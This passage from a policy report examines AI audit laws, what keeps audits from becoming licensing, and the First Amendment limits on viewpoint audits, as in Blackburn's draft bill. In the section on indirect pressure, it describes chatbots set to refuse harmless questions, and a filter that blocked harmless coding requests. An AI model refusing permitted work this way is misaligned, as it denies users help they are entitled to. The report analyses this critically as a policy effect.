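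These changes show that opponents can defeat an audit clause while a bill is under debate. They are weaker evidence of what happens once audits are law and auditors, officials and insurers have come to depend on them. The Sarbanes–Oxley exemption for the smallest public companies is better evidence of that, because Congress granted it eight years after passing the law.

California legislators could also bring back the audit duty fairly easily, because the state has already approved a register of auditors and a framework for verifiers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

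### What keeps an audit from becoming a permit

These cases are too few to show how often audit requirements turn into government licensing, but they give no reason to think this usually happens. They also provide some evidence about which features of a law make it more likely.

The most important factor seems to be whether other rules depend on the auditor's verdict. Credit ratings became powerful once rules for banks and pension funds relied on them. No comparable rules rely on New York's bias audits or the EU's platform audits, and neither has become a permit. The timing also fits. By Partnoy's account, regulators added few references to ratings between 1940 and 1973, and ratings gained little importance. After 1973, the number of references and the importance of ratings both grew rapidly. This evidence is fairly strong, but it comes mostly from one industry, and the bond market changed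 in many other ways over the same years.

An AI law could forbid agencies from making a private audit report the only way to qualify for a contract or loan. The rule that banks now follow is a good model. Under a similar rule, officials could read the audit report but would have to weigh other evidence too. The law would also have to cover rules that agencies write for parties other than the audited companies, such as insurers, because the 1936 rule restricted what banks could buy and placed no duties on issuers.

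There is good evidence that the number of auditors matters, but it doesn't clearly favor having more or fewer. When only three rating agencies were recognized, each had great power over borrowers. Workplace safety regulators had a milder version of this problem when they named just two laboratories for certain product tests. They later opened the work to others and had approved ten by 1993. Having more auditors makes it harder for any one to veto a product. But issuers shopped for generous ratings, and X replaced a critical auditor with one that gave no opinion. Assigning auditors by lottery, as in the Gujarat experiment, would stop companies from choosing their own.

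The EU's experience is decent evidence that an audit's scope can grow without a new vote, but the expanded audits still don't determine whether a platform may operate. A fixed scope may therefore do more to limit costs and political interference than to prevent licensing. It is still worth having, because if a statute lists the harms that auditors may examine, as the Illinois act does, anyone who wants to add political bias to the list has to persuade the legislature.

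Evidence on time limits comes from approval systems, because companies don't have to wait for New York's or the EU's platform auditors before acting. The FDA's original 60-day limit lasted 24 years, so a deadline can work for decades, but a later legislature can remove it. The EU's backlog of medical-device certificates shows how long companies may wait without a deadline. A deadline protects a developer only if the developer may release the model when it expires. The FRONTIER Act's time limits on suspending a model are weaker, because the Secretary of Commerce could keep renewing a final order.

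The case for a right of appeal to a court rests more on reasoning than on past results. Partnoy found that lawsuits did little to discipline rating agencies, but those cases were mainly about ratings that were too generous, whereas a developer would be challenging a report that was too harsh. The speed of an appeal matters as much as the right to bring one. The 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models ended before a court ruled on a customer's challenge. A useful appeal would have to reach a judge within days, but the FRONTIER Act would make most developers wait for a final order.

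Expiry dates have the least evidence behind them, because none of these audit duties had one. The history of ratings supports them indirectly, since the dependence on ratings was hard to undo after decades and might have been easier to undo if each rule had lapsed after a few years unless regulators renewed it. But an expiry date in an audit law ends only the duty to be audited. If a state pension fund had meanwhile decided to invest only in certified AI companies, its policy would remain in force, and developers would still need the certificate.

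## Audits of what AI systems say, and free speech law

An auditor can check whether a developer protects its model weights from theft without examining what the model says about immigration. The Illinois act limits audits to catastrophic risk, but a different law could require auditors to examine a model's answers for political bias. If officials could then punish the developer or block the model, they would be controlling what it says, and the US First Amendment might prohibit that.

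### Blackburn's viewpoint audits

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act of March 2026, formally titled *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026), would create audits of this kind. Section 801 would require an independent third party to audit each "high-risk" AI system every year to detect "any viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation". The provider would have to open its records and systems to the auditor and report the results to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 180 days.

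The draft doesn't define viewpoint discrimination or say what should happen if an auditor finds it. A provider would break the law by skipping the audit or misleading the auditor, but not by getting a bad result. The provider would not have to publish the report.

A system is high-risk if its "deployment context" creates a significant risk to "health, safety, rights, or economic security", and the FTC decides which systems qualify. Software that ranks job applicants probably would qualify, but a general chatbot might not unless the FTC interpreted risks to "rights" broadly. The audits could therefore miss the products conservatives complain about most.

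Senator Blackburn wants to combat what *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026) calls a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures", but the announcement gives no examples. Hiring offers a better argument for the audits. If software marked down applicants who had belonged to a Republican student club, they would probably never find out, but an auditor could.

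*TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the official summary from Senator Blackburn's office, describes audits that "prevent" discrimination, but the bill's text only calls for auditors to "detect" it. Detecting discrimination does not by itself prevent it, because someone still has to change the system, and a developer can ignore what the auditor finds.

### How an auditor would measure political bias

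Hiring software is fairly easy to test for discrimination by political affiliation. An auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of résumés that are identical except that one lists the College Republicans and the other the College Democrats. If the software recommended 300 of the Republicans and 400 of the Democrats for interview, the ratio of their selection rates would be 0.75. A second auditor could repeat the test and should get a similar result.

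Viewpoint discrimination in a chatbot is much harder to measure. An auditor might ask for speeches praising senators from each party and count the refusals, or have people with different political views grade the model's answers about taxes and abortion. But the auditor must first choose the topics and decide which requests are equivalent. A model might refuse to praise one senator because of a criminal conviction rather than the senator's party.

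The auditor also needs a standard of neutrality. An answer that there was no widespread fraud in the 2020 election will annoy more people on the right, and an answer that rent control tends to reduce the supply of housing will annoy more people on the left. Depending on the standard, an auditor could mark both answers as biased or both as accurate.

Such choices can reverse an audit's result. Suppose graders find that a model leans left on 30 of 100 topics, right on 10 and neither way on 60. One auditor reports a left-wing lean of 20 percentage points. Another, working from the same answers, decides that 25 of the left-leaning ones merely state established facts and drops those topics. The model now leans left on five of 75 topics and right on ten, so this auditor reports a right-wing lean of about 7 points.

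The wording of the questions would add to the uncertainty. When UK AISI tested whether models admit to being AI, phrasing explained more of the variation in results than the choice of model did. If the law didn't specify a test method, an auditor would have wide discretion over the result, and so would any official who could choose or discipline auditors.

### Would developers have to retrain their models?

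The Cato Institute objects that Blackburn's audits would "compel labs to train their models in certain ways". The text doesn't require that, because a developer could file a damning report and change nothing. But the report would go to the FTC, whose leaders are appointed by the president and which can already punish deceptive business practices. If a company advertised its model as neutral and the auditor disagreed, the FTC might accuse the company of deceiving customers. Many companies would retrain the model to avoid that dispute.

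An official could also cite a bad audit report when refusing a contract under the draft's purchasing rules on ideological bias, although the draft doesn't link audits to those rules.

Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, similarly predicted that the audits in an earlier outline of the bill could require a pro-conservative slant while Republicans held power.

Cato thinks the audits could also backfire on conservatives. A company might want to sell a religious group a chatbot that keeps out content the group finds inappropriate. Cato fears that a ban on viewpoint discrimination could even force a chatbot designed for Jewish users to offer anti-Semitic content. The draft contains no such ban, and the FTC would first have to class the chatbot as high-risk. But the example shows how much "viewpoint" could cover if Congress later required a good audit result.

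Cato would rather let people choose among models with different leanings. That works well for someone picking a chatbot, but it doesn't help job applicants, who can't choose the software an employer uses to judge them.

### Indirect pressure under the Great American AI Act

The Cato Institute argues that several provisions in the June draft of the Great American AI Act might together lead developers to narrow "the range of lawful speech deemed safe", even though the bill's auditors would look at catastrophic risk and not at political bias. CAISI would write "voluntary" standards for detecting and labeling AI-generated content, but customers, courts and government buyers might come to expect developers to follow them. Developers would also have to publish information about risks, with large fines for knowingly false statements, and the licensed auditors would have reasons to be strict.

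Suppose a student asks a chatbot how a virus enters a cell. The developer knows that its auditor will count dangerous answers but not unnecessary refusals, so it sets the filter to refuse. No official ordered the refusal, and the student has no decision to appeal. Cato calls this "collateral censorship", meaning that a company suppresses lawful speech to protect itself from liability.

Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 had this effect on harmless coding requests, but export controls prompted the filter, and Cato has no example of an audit leading to the same result. Cato also concedes that the draft creates no major new challenges for AI speech. The effect would probably be strongest in biology and computer security, where ordinary questions can resemble dangerous ones, and weak in politics.

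Cato would require standards and compliance duties to be content-neutral and to suppress nothing beyond a short list of catastrophic harms. Legislators could also make auditors report how often a model refuses harmless requests, so that too much caution would count against its developer.

The draft includes a study of "jawboning", in which officials pressure companies to suppress speech without formally ordering it. Cato would prefer to make officials disclose such contacts, and considers export controls a greater danger to speech than jawboning because one official's decision had just taken two models away from all their users.

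### Are a model's answers protected speech?

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private customers. A bank that refused to buy an unaudited model would not violate it, so a developer that lost sales this way would usually have no free speech case. If a law or official required an audit, the developer might have a case, but only if the model's output counts as protected speech.

American courts haven't decided whether chatbot output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech (AEI, *Is Chatbot Output Speech?*, 2025). She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*). The case later settled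 with the question unanswered (Lyons, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, 2026).

Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave, much as an editor does. Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court recognized that social media companies can exercise editorial judgment when they select and arrange posts.

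The mother's lawyers argued that a chatbot's output isn't speech unless it expresses what a human meant to communicate. According to the National Constitution Center, they cited an old case in which judges refused to hear a free speech claim by Blackie, a talking cat, because a cat is not a person. The comparison is limited because a chatbot's developers and users are people with rights of their own. But *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in *Moody* whether content chosen by AI reflects human editorial judgment, and that Conway relied on that passage.

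Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that in August 2026 a judge treated personalized feeds for minors as a "mirror" of users' interests and not as speech. States might also make this argument about chatbots that adapt to each user, though it would be weaker against a developer that had written detailed rules for how its model discusses politics.

People who use AI to express themselves have a clearer free speech claim. In September, a judge blocked Montana's law on political deepfakes over concerns that it discriminated by viewpoint (Manney 2026, *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*). Even if courts decided that a model has no speech of its own, a voter who used one to make a campaign video could object to a law aimed at the video's message.

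### When a license is a prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government rule or order that stops speech before it happens. Courts distrust such restraints more than later punishment, because the public may never learn what the censor blocked. Courts allow some licensing systems, but a system that controls speech needs safeguards.

The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the procedure lacked three protections:

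- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove that the law doesn't protect it.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation.
- The court must decide promptly.

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a newspaper wanted to put newsracks on city sidewalks, but an ordinance let the mayor refuse permits for almost any reason. The Supreme Court let the newspaper challenge the ordinance without first applying for a permit, because a publisher that needs the mayor's approval might soften its criticism, and nobody could prove afterwards that it had.

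The Court added that this reasoning doesn't apply to every permit. A newspaper needs a building permit for its offices, but a law on building permits isn't aimed at expression and is hard to use for censorship. Much of the legal argument about licensing AI is over whether licensing a model is more like licensing a newspaper or requiring a building permit.

An earlier case about export controls suggests that software can be both expressive and functional. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that requiring a license to publish encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final ruling. The decision is not binding, but a developer could borrow its reasoning.

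A developer would also have to sue quickly. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticizes a ruling against xAI in which the judge found that waiting almost three months to sue weakened the company's claim of irreparable harm.

### When the government may require disclosure

A law that only requires a company to publish an audit compels speech without restricting it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a court might apply.

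Laws that dictate what someone must say usually face strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely can. Speech about a commercial product gets less protection. Under *Central Hudson*, a law regulating such speech must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.

*Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, set the most lenient test. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass this test. But judges disagree about what counts as uncontroversial, and some would apply the test only to disclosures that prevent deception. Justice Clarence Thomas has written that the Supreme Court "should reconsider Zauderer", according to AEI.

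In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court found that these reports were not commercial speech and that the law was probably unconstitutional. It suggested that the state might instead require a company to release a sample of the posts it had removed, without explaining why. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2024) points out that the court admitted that requirement might be unconstitutional too.

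California did better in March 2026, when xAI challenged a law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, according to the decision quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Applying the *Central Hudson* test, he refused to block the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The case went to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute filed a brief supporting transparency in July (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

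### Three audit designs in court

A yearly audit of how a company manages catastrophic risk is the easiest kind to defend under free speech law. The auditor examines the company's conduct by inspecting locks, logs and test records, and it checks questions of fact, such as whether the company ran a test it promised. The company also writes its own framework, so it doesn't have to adopt the government's opinion on a disputed subject.

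Not all lawyers would accept this defense. NetChoice told Tennessee legislators in April that a bill requiring safety plans, outside audits and risk disclosures raised "serious First Amendment concerns". It could cite a Ninth Circuit case in which the court applied strict scrutiny to a child-safety law because the law required companies to give opinions on whether content was harmful. A developer could argue that describing the risk of catastrophe also requires giving an opinion.

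A dispute over California's climate laws may help clarify which audit disclosures the government can require. The Ninth Circuit paused a law requiring companies to report climate-related risks but not one requiring emissions data. O'Melveny notes that the court gave no reasons. At a hearing in January 2026, the judges asked how standardized facts differ from a narrative that depends on judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. If the court adopts that distinction, a summary saying that a developer ran nine of ten promised tests would be less vulnerable to a free speech challenge than one assessing whether its models are acceptably safe.

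A published bias audit is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, though how much more depends on what the auditor measures. New York's impact ratios for race and sex are standardized numbers about hiring decisions. A finding that a chatbot treats conservative ideas unfairly is much closer to the reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Blackburn's draft would send the findings to the FTC without requiring publication, but that might not protect the draft from a challenge, because the reports in the child-safety case were also confidential.

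Bernal's ruling for California would not help Blackburn much either. Bernal ruled that way partly because nothing in the training-data law suggested an attempt to steer what models say. The complaint about biased data had come from an outside supporter, not from a legislator or the text. Under Blackburn's bill, however, auditors would look for viewpoint discrimination, and Blackburn has said which viewpoint needs protection.

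A Colorado case nearly produced a ruling on this point. In April 2026, xAI sued on free speech grounds over a law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it would have to change the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's views on fairness (Barnes & Thornburg). The Justice Department joined on xAI's side, but on equal protection grounds. A judge paused enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's request for an injunction (NTD, *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law*, 2026). Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one focused on transparency (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, thinks this may leave the court with nothing to decide. If xAI's free speech argument is right, it would apply equally to a law requiring Grok to be politically neutral.

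Requiring a model to pass a content audit is the design most vulnerable to a free speech challenge of the three. If a model could not launch until an auditor had approved its political answers, the auditor would play the same role as Maryland's film board. Using a private firm would not help, because the law would still require the firm's approval. The procedure would need *Freedman*'s protections and a standard clear enough to satisfy *Lakewood*. Even then, the government would have to justify favoring some viewpoints over others, which is close to impossible. Its best chance would be to persuade a court that the answers aren't speech.

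Requiring models to pass a test for dangerous capabilities would be a closer legal question. The government could argue that testing whether a model can help someone make a virus has nothing to do with anyone's opinions, and that preventing mass deaths is as compelling an interest as any. A developer could reply that instructions are still speech and that blocking the model would also block millions of harmless answers. A court would probably be more sympathetic to the government if the evidence of danger were specific and the restriction brief.

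The FRONTIER Act's suspension power would raise the same dispute even without a requirement to pass an audit. A developer would have to request a hearing on a provisional order, whereas under *Freedman* the government must go to court. The bill does let courts hear constitutional objections during the order's 45 days. That would probably be enough if judges saw the suspension as a safety order about a hazardous product. If they saw it as a restraint on speech, Congress would probably have to require the Secretary to go to court before issuing the order or very soon afterwards.
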